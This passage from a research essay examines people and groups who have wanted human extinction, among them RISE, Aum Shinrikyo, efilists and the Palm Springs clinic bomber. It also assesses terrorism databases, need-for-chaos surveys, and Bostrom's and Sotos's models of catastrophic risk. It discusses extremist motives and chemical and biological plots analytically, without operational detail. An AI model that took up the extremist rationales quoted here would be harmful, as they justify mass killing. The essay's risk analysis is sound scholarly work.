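| The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord | White Christian believers | Stored cyanide, and carried out robbery, arson and bombings | Killing sinners to hasten the Messiah's return |
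| Heaven's Gate | Its members, in another form | 39 members killed themselves | Escape from the earth |
| Peoples Temple | Everyone outside the group | More than 900 people died, about 300 of them children | Death of its own members |

None of the five groups sought to kill everyone. RISE clearly sought to kill nearly everyone, and Aum probably did for a time. That is enough to refute the claim that every violent movement limits its killing to a particular enemy. But RISE had fewer than ten members, and in Aum the wish may have been limited to Asahara and a small circle around him. These cases are among the most famous because they are the most extreme, so they cannot show how common such groups are.

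Asahara, Schwander and Ellison, whose groups wanted to kill outsiders, expected a better life on earth and needed people to live there. Applewhite, whose group accepted its own members' deaths, could ignore the people he left behind because he expected the better life to be elsewhere. A group that wanted to kill everyone would have to believe both that death is a release and that it has a duty to give that release to everyone else.

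Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, came closest to believing that everyone should be killed, because under his doctrine of poa, killing was a service to the victim. He exempted his own followers, but only because he thought their training would save them. If he had lost confidence in the training, he could have withdrawn the exemption.

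## People who have called for human extinction

Asahara wanted his followers to outlive everyone else, but a few people have wanted no one to survive. Some say they want to protect nature, some want to end suffering, and others simply hate people. Most of them have only written about it, and the few who turned violent each attacked a single building. What they have written should therefore be assessed separately from what they have done.

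### For the sake of nature

The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humankind a cancer, has come closest to a plan for killing everyone. It welcomes people's decisions not to have children but thinks voluntary childlessness would take too long to save the planet. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) reports that the group urges a lone person or a few radicals to exterminate humanity on their own initiative. Torres adds that almost no other advocates of extinction have called for this.

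Nobody has linked the group to an attack. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* describes the group as "amorphous", and it may never have had more than one member. The group's manifesto appears on the website of the Church of Euthanasia, a small American organization that stages absurdist protests, which makes it harder to tell whether the author was proposing a plan or trying to shock.

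Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal*, a newspaper for radical environmentalists in the United States, that made an "urgent" request for research on a virus that would kill every human and nothing else. Its author insisted that a virus that harmed other species would be "just another technological fix". It is also unclear how serious this author was, because the newspaper often printed provocations, including a 1987 essay, under the pen name Miss Ann Thropy, that welcomed AIDS as a check on population. Earth First! activists sabotaged logging equipment, but there is no evidence that any of them acted on the request.

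Pentti Linkola, a Finnish fisherman and writer who died in 2020, said he would sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite this as an example of extreme environmentalism, but millions of deaths would fall far short of human extinction. Linkola compared the earth to an overcrowded lifeboat whose occupants must keep others out to survive, so he expected some people to live. Spiked's *From Finland to west London* (2007) reports that he also advocated compulsory abortion. There is no record of him attacking anyone.

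The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which began in 1991, wants humanity to disappear but rejects violence and compulsion. Its supporters ask people to stop having children, so everyone now alive would live out their natural lives. Knight (2000) offered this alternative in *These EXIT Times, Special Earth First! Journal Edition*, whose title includes the name of the newspaper that had printed the request for a virus.

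One man did use violence to try to reduce births, taking hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland in 2010. According to Mind Matters' *IVF Clinic Bomber Infected by Anti-Humanism* (2025), he demanded that the channel stop encouraging the birth of "parasitic human infants" and instead broadcast programmes promoting sterilisation. The police shot him dead, and the hostages survived. He may well have wanted humanity to die out, but he tried to achieve this by persuading a television audience.

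Comparing humanity to a disease is weak evidence that someone wants human extinction. James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help keep the earth habitable, wrote that humans behave in some ways like a pathogen or the cells of a tumour, according to Spiked's *Time to shoot down this anti-human outlook* (2008). Lovelock wanted civilisation to survive, while the Gaia Liberation Front used almost the same comparison to argue for killing everyone.

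### The benevolent world-exploder

In 1958 the Scottish philosopher R. N. Smart published a short argument against negative utilitarianism, the view that people should aim to minimise suffering. He was responding to Karl Popper, who had proposed that governments should try to reduce misery rather than maximise happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with "a weapon capable of instantly and painlessly destroying the human race". PJ Media's *The Killers Who Are Doing You a Favor* (2025) quotes this passage.

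Every life contains some suffering, and the weapon would prevent all future human suffering without causing any. If only suffering matters, the ruler therefore has a duty to use it. Smart considered the objection that such a ruler would be a tyrant and that tyranny leads to misery in the long run, and he replied that there would be no long run if everyone were dead.

Smart called this ruler the "benevolent world-exploder" and thought the conclusion was a good reason to reject the theory. Negative utilitarians have answered him in several ways.

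Some give up the strict version of the theory, in which only suffering counts. Suppose a life contains 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering. Under the strict version, the life has a value of minus 5, and the world would be better without it. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the life has a value of 100 minus 50, or plus 50, and ending it would be a loss. But this weaker version would still favour extinction if most lives contained enough suffering.

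Others say that frustrating people's wishes is what matters morally. On this view, killing people who want to live harms them even if they feel no pain. But someone who only added up frustrated wishes could still decide that extinction would prevent more of them in future generations than it would cause among people alive today.

The philosopher Knutsson argues that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem. If the aim is to create as much well-being as possible, it might be right to kill everyone alive so that other beings could spread more well-being beyond the earth. This doesn't make the negative utilitarians' conclusion any more acceptable. Torres quotes Knutsson's own view that an empty world would be the best possible one, although Knutsson would not call it good.

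The most important reply for public safety is that nobody has the weapon Smart imagined, which could kill everyone instantly and painlessly, and that a negative utilitarian should oppose any attempt that might leave survivors in misery. This is a reliable safeguard only if no such weapon exists and believers judge their chances of success correctly.

### Philosophers who want humanity to end without killing

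The South African philosopher David Benatar is the best-known defender of antinatalism, the view that having children is wrong. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. On this view, people who are never born avoid life's pains and miss nothing.

Benatar concludes that humanity should die out, but only through people choosing not to have children, and he rejects killing people to achieve this. He accepts that it might be right to create some new people during the decline, because the last generation could otherwise have miserable lives. His argument is about whether to start a life, and it does not imply that ending one is good.

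Some earlier pessimists agreed that humanity should end. In the nineteenth century, the German philosopher Philipp Mainländer recommended that everyone stop having children. His contemporary Eduard von Hartmann wanted to end all life in the universe and expected people to eventually find a way, according to Torres's Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions*.

### Efilism and the Palm Springs bombing

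Efilism, named after "life" spelled backwards, spread through YouTube and message boards. Efilists extend antinatalism to every creature that can feel, and believe all sentient life should end. Torres estimates in Truthdig that there are perhaps a few hundred of them, and writes that they would press a "big red button" to erase the world. One leading advocate has said he would accept the slow torture of every living thing if that were the only way to end sentient life.

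Pro-mortalists believe that it is better to die sooner than later, and some of them think this can justify killing people without their consent. Torres treats pro-mortalism as part of efilism, but *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) treats it as a step beyond efilism.

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old who called himself a pro-mortalist, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people. His stated aim was "sterilizing this planet of the disease we call life". According to Public Seminar (2025), he also identified with negative utilitarianism. He believed that life is suffering and that parents impose it on children without their consent.

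Bartkus is the clearest case of someone acting violently on a doctrine of extinction. His attack did nothing to bring extinction closer, and the fertility clinic's director said that its stored embryos had survived. It also contradicted his manifesto, which said that death should preferably be peaceful. His beliefs explain why he chose a fertility clinic. Grief may explain the timing, since a close friend who shared those beliefs had died about a month earlier.

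The FBI described the attack both as terrorism driven by "antinatalist beliefs" and as the work of a man with "nihilistic ideations". Marc-André Argentino, a Canadian researcher whom Baumgartner cites, distinguishes efilism, which holds that there is a moral duty to end suffering, from nihilism, which denies that life has any objective meaning or moral rules. An efilist could therefore be more willing than a nihilist to spend years on a plan, but also more open to moral argument.

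Bartkus complained that censorship had made it impossible to find like-minded people online, but investigators said he had met one, Daniel Park, on antinatalist forums. They said both men believed that people should not exist. In June 2025, federal prosecutors charged Park, who was from Washington State, with supplying Bartkus with material for explosives. Park died in custody later that month, before he could stand trial.

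If the allegation is true, their shared doctrine helped them meet part of the group requirement, the need to find others who want humanity gone. But most people on those forums did not support the attack. Moderators of an efilist forum on Reddit condemned it, even though efilism favours the end of all sentient life.

### School attackers who wrote about killing mankind

Some school attackers have written that they wanted everyone dead, without claiming that this would help nature or reduce suffering. *Who shapes global risk*, an online review of research on who might cause a global catastrophe, reports that Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine attackers, wrote in his diary that he wanted to kill mankind. The diary entry makes it more plausible that he would have pressed Torres's doomsday button.

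However, Harris's behaviour suggests that he made exceptions and cared about how others would see him. Shortly before the attack, he met a friend outside the school and told him to go home. Torres writes that Harris and Dylan Klebold, the other attacker, wanted their attack to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and people who want to rival a famous killer usually want someone to remember them.

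In November 2007 Pekka-Eric Auvinen, an 18-year-old student, killed eight people and himself at his school in Jokela, Finland. Furedi (2007) reported the next day in *Finnish school shooting* that Auvinen had declared "war against humanity". He wrote that the death of the whole human race would solve its problems, but he also described himself as a natural selector who would eliminate the unfit. These ideas contradict each other, because selection only makes sense if the fit survive.

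Matti Saari, who killed ten people at a college in Kauhajoki, Finland, the following year, had also expressed contempt for mankind. The sociologist Frank Furedi blamed attitudes like these partly on a culture that sees humanity as a source of pollution. Millions of people have encountered that idea without attacking anyone, so it explains very little by itself. Saari seems more likely to have been copying Auvinen.

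### Nihilistic violent extremism

In 2025 US law enforcement adopted the category of nihilistic violent extremism for crimes motivated mainly by hatred of society as a whole and a wish to make it collapse. The category is very broad. Read's *The age of radical message-board utilitarian terrorism* calls it an umbrella for everyone from school shooters to paedophile rings. *Nihilistic violent extremism*, a 2026 Jewish World Review column on recent attacks, says that six of the attackers fit "something like the nihilistic pattern", which is too vague to show whether any of them wanted humanity to end.

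The best-known network in this category is 764, whose members find children online and coerce them into sexual acts and self-harm. Court documents quoted by Baumgartner describe its purpose as "destroying civilized society through the corruption and exploitation of vulnerable populations". This is the authorities' description, and many members may mainly want power over their victims and status within the network. Even if it is accurate, destroying civilised society is not the same as killing everyone.

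No Lives Matter, an offshoot of 764, comes closer to omnicide. Baumgartner writes that its followers want "total annihilation" and do not plan to build anything afterwards, unlike militant accelerationists, neo-Nazis who want society to collapse so that they can build an all-white state. But he also says the group should be understood through its glorification of mass shooters. The violence linked to it has mostly been attacks on individuals, and I know of no evidence that it has tried to kill on a global scale.

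The words "no lives matter" also appear in the manifesto of Solomon Henderson, a 17-year-old who killed a girl and himself at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. The manifesto combined despair with racial hatred and admiration for earlier killers. According to Baumgartner, Henderson and the 15-year-old girl who had attacked a Christian school in Wisconsin the month before both hoped to join the ranks of mass killers. Whatever they wrote about humanity, both wanted fame among people who would outlive them.

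### Torres's survey

In 2018 Torres published two papers on people who might want to destroy the world. One set out a framework based on the doomsday button, and the other looked for real people who had expressed a wish to destroy humanity or civilisation. Torres grouped these people by motive.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | James Ellison of the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord |
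| People with "misguided" ethics | Strong negative utilitarians |
| Radical environmentalists | The Gaia Liberation Front |
| People with idiosyncratic motives | Eric Harris |
| Machine superintelligence | None so far |
| Hostile extraterrestrials | None so far |

The survey shows that people have come to want human extinction from very different starting points. But as Knutsson pointed out in a comment on Torres's work, a survey of expressed wishes leaves out people who keep quiet about wanting to kill everyone, or about moral views that imply they should. Anyone seriously planning such an attack would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

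The survey can also include people who did not call for human extinction. Ellison, for example, did not want to kill everyone, because he expected white Christians to survive. *Who shapes global risk* cites a 2020 paper in which Justin Meggitt warns that writers apply the term "apocalyptic terrorism" too readily, because many groups, like the Islamic State, take up or drop prophecy as their circumstances change.

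Some examples depend heavily on speculation. Torres's 2016 paper includes Marvin Heemeyer in its idiosyncratic category. Heemeyer was a welder who had a long dispute with his Colorado town over zoning. In 2004 he demolished several buildings with an armoured bulldozer and then killed himself. Nobody else died. Torres asks what someone like him might do with a grudge against civilisation as a whole, but Heemeyer had no such grudge.

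Many people also imagine the end of the world without meaning to cause it. *The desire to end the world*, an online essay, recounts how its writer hated kindergarten and dreamed that a nuclear war would destroy it. A survey based only on statements could not distinguish a passing fantasy like this from a serious intention.

In 2023, Torres sorted people by aim as well as motive, which at least keeps cases like Ellison's apart from people who want extinction. In the same paper, Torres considers Luke Kemp's idea of "Agents of Doom". Kemp argues that the main danger comes from powerful institutions, such as large militaries and technology companies, that create catastrophic risks without wanting a catastrophe. Torres concludes that researchers should study both these institutions and people who want to destroy the world.

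Torres has since used the term "pro-extinctionist" more broadly, to include people who want artificial successors to replace humans. One example in Truthdig is the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can use the planet's resources. Shiller is making a philosophical argument, not calling for murder. Torres also applies the label to people who say they want to prevent human extinction, and many of them would reject it.

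### Whether any group has acted on the wish

| Person or group | What they said they wanted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Gaia Liberation Front | Every human dead | Published a manifesto |
| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Extinction through childlessness | Campaigned peacefully |
| Bartkus | The end of all life | Bombed a clinic, killing only himself |
| Harris and Auvinen | Mankind dead, though Auvinen also wanted to select the fit | Killed people at their schools |
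| 764 | The destruction of civilised society, according to court documents | Abused and coerced children |
| No Lives Matter | Total annihilation, according to Baumgartner | Glorified killers, with some violence against individuals |

No known organised group has both wanted to kill every human and tried to do it. RISE, the environmentalist group that planned to poison Chicago's water, took practical steps but wanted 16 people to survive. A group that gave up early without telling anyone would leave no record, so we cannot be sure that none has existed.

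Some individuals have wanted everyone dead, but these lone cases don't show that any movement has. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement has sustained a community around extinction for more than 30 years, with a name, a newsletter and a shared goal, though it is unwilling to kill. Its existence makes it less convincing that movements don't want everyone dead because people can only organise against a particular enemy.

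The main reason no violent extinction movement has appeared may be that the people who argue for human extinction are usually not the ones willing to kill. Most of them argue for it out of concern for animals or for those who suffer, which usually makes them oppose killing. The school attackers were willing to kill, but their reasons were personal and they had no programme that others could join. Most of them acted alone, and Harris had only one partner.

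A group can nevertheless form around an unusual moral philosophy and become violent. Public Seminar compares Bartkus with the Zizians, a small group that grew out of California's rationalist community and whose members are accused of several killings. The Zizians said they wanted to protect all sentient life, so they are not an example of a group that wanted extinction, but their case suggests that concern for suffering does not always prevent violence.

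Bartkus argued for extinction and was willing to use violence, and prosecutors believed he had help from someone who shared his views. The case involved two people rather than a movement, and the bombing was far from an attempt to kill everyone. But it shows that we cannot assume every future advocate of extinction will reject violence.

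## How common the wish is: databases and surveys

Nobody knows how many people share Bartkus's wish. When a reader asked David Althaus, who studies malevolent people in positions of power, whether anyone had tried to count omnicidal people, he replied that he knew of no quantitative estimate, and nobody appears to have published one since. He was more worried about people like Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who did enormous harm but, he thought, would not have wanted to destroy the world.

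The nearest substitutes for a direct measure of the wish to kill everyone are lists of terrorist groups, catalogues of plots involving unconventional weapons, and surveys of the public. Researchers built all of them for other purposes.

### The goals of 648 terrorist groups

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008), a RAND study, lists 648 groups that were active between 1968 and 2006. Jones and Libicki used each group's statements and actions to judge its goal, then sorted the goals into six categories, from narrowest to broadest.

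| Goal | What the group wants |
|---|---|
| Status quo | To defend an existing regime or border against groups that want to change it |
| Policy change | To make a government change particular policies, such as its treatment of animals |
| Territorial change | To take territory from a state, for independence, autonomy or union with another state |
| Regime change | To overthrow a government and replace it |
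| Empire | To overthrow several governments and rule in their place, for example as a caliphate |
| Social revolution | To change people's social or cultural norms |

None of these categories fits a wish for extinction, because each leaves people alive to be governed, freed or reformed. Jones and Libicki would have had to leave out an omnicidal group or file it under a goal it did not have, probably social revolution, so their study cannot show whether such groups existed. It has a chapter on how the police broke up Aum Shinrikyo, but none of its categories fits what Asahara reportedly wanted in 1990.

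The study does show that most groups had modest goals. Nearly two-thirds had fewer than 100 members, and almost 30 per cent of these small groups wanted only a change of policy, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the larger groups. These figures imply that about a fifth of all the groups wanted only policy change. Roughly half of the groups with more than 10,000 members wanted to replace a government.

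Of the 586 groups with enough data to compare, about 37 per cent were nationalist, 37 per cent left-wing, 21 per cent religious and 5 per cent right-wing. Most nationalist and left-wing programmes need living people to benefit from them, so these figures support the argument from beneficiaries. But RAND's left-wing category also includes environmental and animal rights groups. If the Gaia Liberation Front had carried out an attack, RAND would probably have counted it as left-wing, and the totals would not have distinguished it from Marxist groups.

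The list is also incomplete. Jones and Libicki drew it from a database of terrorist incidents that covered only international attacks until 1998. RISE was a domestic group that never completed an attack, so it probably isn't on the list. *Introducing Extended Data on Terrorist Groups (EDTG), 1970 to 2016* (Hou, Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2020) provides a newer list of 760 groups and their main goals, based on the Global Terrorism Database. It covers groups that engaged in attacks, so it probably excludes RISE too.

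Such lists could miss thousands of short-lived groups. The political scientist David Rapoport once guessed that 90 per cent of terrorist groups collapse within a year. Only about 26 per cent of the 586 groups did, which leaves about 434 that lasted longer. If Rapoport was right, those 434 were a tenth of all the groups that ever formed, and more than 3,700 are missing. His guess may be far too high. But a group that wanted everyone dead would be especially likely to collapse early, because its recruits might go to the police, as RISE's did.

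### Plots with unconventional weapons

Guns and bombs cannot kill everyone, so attempts to obtain more powerful weapons may be a better place to look for the wish to do so. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps a catalogue of ideologically motivated plots and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It held 517 events when Binder and Ackerman introduced it in *Pick Your POICN*. Binder reports in *Foundational Datasets* (2025) that the catalogue's successor holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks.

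| Motive | All events | Attacks and attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 |
| Ethnic or nationalist | 126 | 56 |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 |
| Cult | 44 | 27 |
| Possibly criminal | 43 | 12 |
| Left-wing | 41 | 28 |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 |
| Animal rights | 11 | 8 |
| Environmental | 2 | 2 |
| Other, including Sikh | 23 | 12 |

Formal groups were responsible for 64 per cent of the events, individuals for 14 per cent, and cells of two to nine people for 8 per cent. The type of attacker in the rest is unknown. The attacks killed at least 546 people in 35 years, fewer than died in one day at Jonestown.

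These motives show which cause an attacker served but not how many people he wanted to kill. "Cult", for example, covers both Aum's 1990 botulinum attempt and its later attacks on particular enemies.

The weapons are a little more informative. More than 80 per cent of the attacks used chemicals, which harm only people near the place of release. Only 28 used biological agents, and since 2011 all of the biological attacks and attempts have used toxins, poisons made by living things that do not spread from person to person. So for more than a decade, no ideological attacker in the catalogue has tried to release anything that could start an epidemic. This could be because nobody wanted to or because nobody could. Using a toxin does not rule out a larger aim, since Asahara reportedly hoped to reach the whole world with one.

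The catalogue also leaves out many of the people most likely to hate everyone. War on the Rocks reported before the catalogue's release that it would exclude incidents with criminal or "personal/idiosyncratic" motives. It could therefore leave out a poison attack by someone like Eric Harris, who wrote that he wanted to kill mankind but had no ideological programme.

START has since begun a separate catalogue of criminal cases, with 71 events so far, most of them since 2014. Individuals carried out 87 per cent of these. Some attackers poisoned members of the public to hurt an employer or a business rival, and Binder notes that a few criminals intend general harm. Of the 541 individuals in a third START database, 12 each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. Someone with a private grudge can clearly kill many people, but such a grudge is very different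 from a wish to kill everyone.

This database of individuals goes back to 1932, early enough to include Schwander and Pera, the founders of RISE, but it lists nobody with an environmental motive. Either the two are missing, or START has classified them under another motive, perhaps because prosecutors described them as racists. A researcher who searched the database for environmental extremists would therefore miss RISE's plan to kill nearly everyone, the clearest such plan known.

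Binder acknowledges other gaps. START uses only public sources, and about a third of the 541 individuals operated in the United States, probably because American courts publish more than most. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two in all the other years since 1990. START knows of 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and Binder suspects there may be many more among people who went on to use ordinary weapons.

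The number of recorded events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. All the attacks recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia. So far, the data show no sign that a growing number of people want to kill everyone.

### The need for chaos

Surveys can reach people who have never joined a group or planned an attack. The best-known research on destructive wishes among the public is by the political scientists Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, who devised a "need for chaos" scale while studying why people share hostile rumours about politicians. The scale measures how strongly people agree with certain statements. Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* gives three examples: that society should be "burned to the ground", that natural disasters in other countries are thrilling, and that the respondent sometimes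 has an urge to ruin beautiful things.

Another statement on the scale comes closest to omnicide. Respondents say whether they fantasise about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Agreeing is not a wish for extinction, because some people survive, as in the outcome RISE wanted. The disaster is also natural, so respondents who agree aren't saying that they would help to cause it.

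*Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) reports large representative surveys that used the scale in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Science News, about 15 per cent of the roughly 5,000 Americans surveyed leaned towards chaos, and 5 per cent scored highest.

Among people with high scores, the researchers found some who seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake and others who wanted to clear the way for a better society. PsyPost (2022) quotes them as saying that a considerable fraction of the roughly 20 per cent with a strong need for chaos imagined rebuilding institutions without violence. Chaos-seekers had no common politics. Many felt that society had pushed them to the margins and seemed to see disorder as a chance to gain status, which they could only have if other people were alive to grant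 it.

Press coverage has made the results sound more alarming. VICE's *A Shocking Number of Americans Want to ‘Just Let Them All Burn’* called the wish to watch the world burn "a frighteningly common feeling", but its headline comes from a statement about political and social institutions, not people. *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?* (Elwood, 2021) puts the share at around 40 per cent, but this includes people who chose the middle of the scale, who may be undecided, bored or unsure what the question means.

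Later research on support for political violence suggests that the true figures could be much lower. In 2022 Sean Westwood and colleagues tested why surveys found so much of this support in the United States. The typical earlier estimate was 18.5 per cent, but it fell to 2.9 per cent when they made the questions more specific and accounted for inattentive respondents. The need for chaos statements are similarly vague, and "burned to the ground" can easily be a figure of speech, though the same correction can't simply be applied to them.

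### Questions about extinction itself

Few surveys have asked about human extinction directly, and those that have usually ask how bad it would be. Stefan Schubert and colleagues surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States in 2019. Most thought that humanity should prevent its extinction, but many did not think extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. That is a moral judgement, and someone who holds it can still be horrified by both outcomes.

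In 2016 Public Policy Polling jokingly asked American voters to choose between Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and a giant meteor hitting the earth, and 13 per cent chose the meteor, presumably to complain about the candidates. No published survey seems to have asked a representative sample whether they would press a doomsday button like the one Torres imagined, and the answers might be no more serious.

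### Why surveys cannot find a very rare wish

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that one person in 10 million wants everyone dead. A survey of 5,000 people would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including even one of them. Now suppose that 2 per cent of respondents answer yes or no at random without reading the questions. About 50 of them will say yes, so 1 per cent of the sample will appear to want human extinction. Worldwide, that would be 80 million people, when the true number is 800.

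Careless and joking answers are at least this common in surveys. In a 2022 experiment by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of adults under 30 in an online opt-in survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Better samples and questions that catch inattentive people reduce the problem, but they would have to work almost perfectly to measure a wish this rare.

Even if 5,000 randomly chosen people all answered a survey honestly and none said they wanted to kill everyone, researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that the true share was below about 3 in 5,000, or almost 5 million people worldwide. A survey of ordinary size therefore cannot show whether there are 800 such people in the world or millions.

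Even a sincere yes to a survey question about wanting everyone dead may be weak evidence that the person would act on it. In 1993 the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets reported that most of the American students they questioned had fantasised about killing someone. The United States had about one murder for every 10,000 people that year. People who imagine killing everyone are presumably much less likely to act than those who imagine a single murder, since the task is harder and most of them soon lose interest.

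Secrecy distorts the figures in the other direction. A person with a real plan would probably lie to a pollster, so a survey may miss him while counting people who were joking. Databases miss him too unless somebody talks or he makes an attempt. If Schwander and Pera had quarrelled in December 1971 and given up, there would probably be no record of RISE.

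## How much a rare wish adds to the risk of catastrophe

Databases and surveys cannot show how many people want everyone dead, so some researchers have asked how dangerous a very small number of such people would be. The danger depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe and how often an attempt would work.

### What a one-in-a-million chance adds up to

Suppose N people can attempt a global catastrophe, and each has a chance p of trying in any one year. The expected number of attempts a year is N × p. If each person decides independently, the chance that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

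The numbers in the following example are invented. Say that p is one in a million, and that one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

| People able to try | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance of a success in a year | Chance of a success in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | About 1% | About 1 in 100,000 | About 0.1% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.99% | About 1 in 100 | About 63% |

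The yearly risk from the larger group is a thousand times higher, even though its members are no more violent than those of the smaller one. So a wish that is too rare to matter when few people have the means to act on it could matter a great deal if many people had them.

A tenfold error in any of the three numbers changes the expected number of successes tenfold, and nobody has a good estimate of any of them. A peaceful past also gives only limited reassurance. Suppose that 10,000 people had been able to cause a catastrophe for 30 years and none had tried. We could then be 95 per cent confident only that p was below about 1 in 100,000 a year. If p were that high among 10 million people, we should expect 100 attempts a year.

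### Whether people with the wish also have the ability

The model's most doubtful assumption is that people who could cause a catastrophe are as likely to want one as anyone else.

People with the skills to cause a catastrophe may be less likely to want one. Learning to engineer a pathogen takes years of study among colleagues and supervisors, who may notice something wrong, as the hospital staff did with Steven Pera of RISE. Training also gives people careers and friendships to lose. Dario Amodei worries that AI could break this link between ability and a stable character.

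But people who want a catastrophe can also set out to acquire the means. Suppose again that 800 people in the world want everyone dead, or one in 10 million. If 10,000 people gained the ability at random, the chance that any of them shared the wish would be only about 1 in 1,000. If just one of the 800 deliberately trained to become one of those 10,000, the share among the capable would be at least 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the share in the general population. A group that wants a catastrophe can also gain the ability by recruiting scientists, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

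The chance of success probably also varies, since many of the 10 million people in the example would have much less skill than the original 10,000. If only one in a million of their attempts succeeded, ten attempts a year would create no more risk than the specialists did alone. Easier technology therefore increases the danger only if it also gives new users a reasonable chance of success.

### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

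In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen, so the category is much wider than people who want human extinction. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is also well short of extinction. It is the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

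Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people would probably each have destroyed a city, and civilisation would not have survived. He then considers a weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if it were a small nuclear bomb. But if it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one group would need to succeed.

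His main input is the size of the residual. He has no data for it, but he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or more than 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that people are so varied that some fraction will choose almost any action, however self-defeating, and that more would choose to destroy a city after somebody had set an example. That is a good reason to think the number isn't zero, but it gives little idea of how large it is. The figure is for people who would destroy a city, and presumably far fewer would kill everyone.

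Bostrom argues that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that we don't know how destructive a new weapon would be, so we don't know whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one, a range of about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude, the chance that halving helps is about a tenth when our uncertainty spans three orders and a twentieth when it spans six.

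In the N and p model, by contrast, halving p always halves the expected number of attempts. How much it reduces the chance of at least one attempt depends on how many we expect to begin with. If we expect 0.01 attempts a year, halving p almost exactly halves that chance. If we expect ten, it reduces the chance from more than 99.99 per cent to about 99.3 per cent. Bostrom's conclusion applies to a world that already has an easy and devastating weapon. In a world where only a few specialists could build one, deterring or excluding half of the dangerous people would be well worth doing. Bostrom makes a similar point, noting that laboratories could screen applicants while a new technique still required rare expertise.

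He leaves open whether such a technology is possible. If it is, he thinks governments would need to be able to watch almost everyone closely enough to intercept an attack.

### Sotos's model of how long civilisations last

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos applied a similar model to the question of why we have found no signs of other civilisations. In his model, E people, groups or states control a means of ending civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of using it. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), so it has an even chance of ending within roughly 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

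| E | P, per year | Median survival | Time until the chance of an end reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00035 | About 1,000 years | About 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 700 years | About 10 years |
| 1 million | 1 in a billion | About 700 years | About 10 years |

Sotos thinks E is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To see how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million authors' names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He considers 10,000 a reasonable value for E after a few new discoveries, and thinks a million might be reasonable if hospitals around the world employed people to engineer viruses for treating cancer. If E grew by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time for civilisation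 of 600 years would fall to about 190.

Sotos's inputs are much weaker than his mathematics. Having written papers about genetics doesn't show that someone could make and spread a weapon that ends civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He has no data on P, and because P also includes accidents and incompetence, it doesn't measure how many people want a catastrophe. He also assumes that the weapon never fails. If one use in a thousand succeeded, a median of 700 years would become 700,000.

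Sotos describes his survival times as a best case for any given average P, because they would be shorter if P varied between people. This is correct if we know the average, but uncertainty about the average lengthens the expected survival time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the weapon and that P is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. Putting the average of the two values into the model gives civilisation less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. But if the lower value is right, civilisation almost certainly lasts the century, so the real chance is about 50 per cent. We have too little evidence about P to predict either doom or safety with confidence.

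If somebody acquires the weapon specifically to end civilisation, P for that person is 1, and the model's survival time falls to zero regardless of the averages.

### Three routes from terrorism to global catastrophe

In both models, the catastrophe is a single act by someone who already has the weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists might cause one, which differ in how much the attacker must want it, how much skill it takes and how much depends on circumstances.

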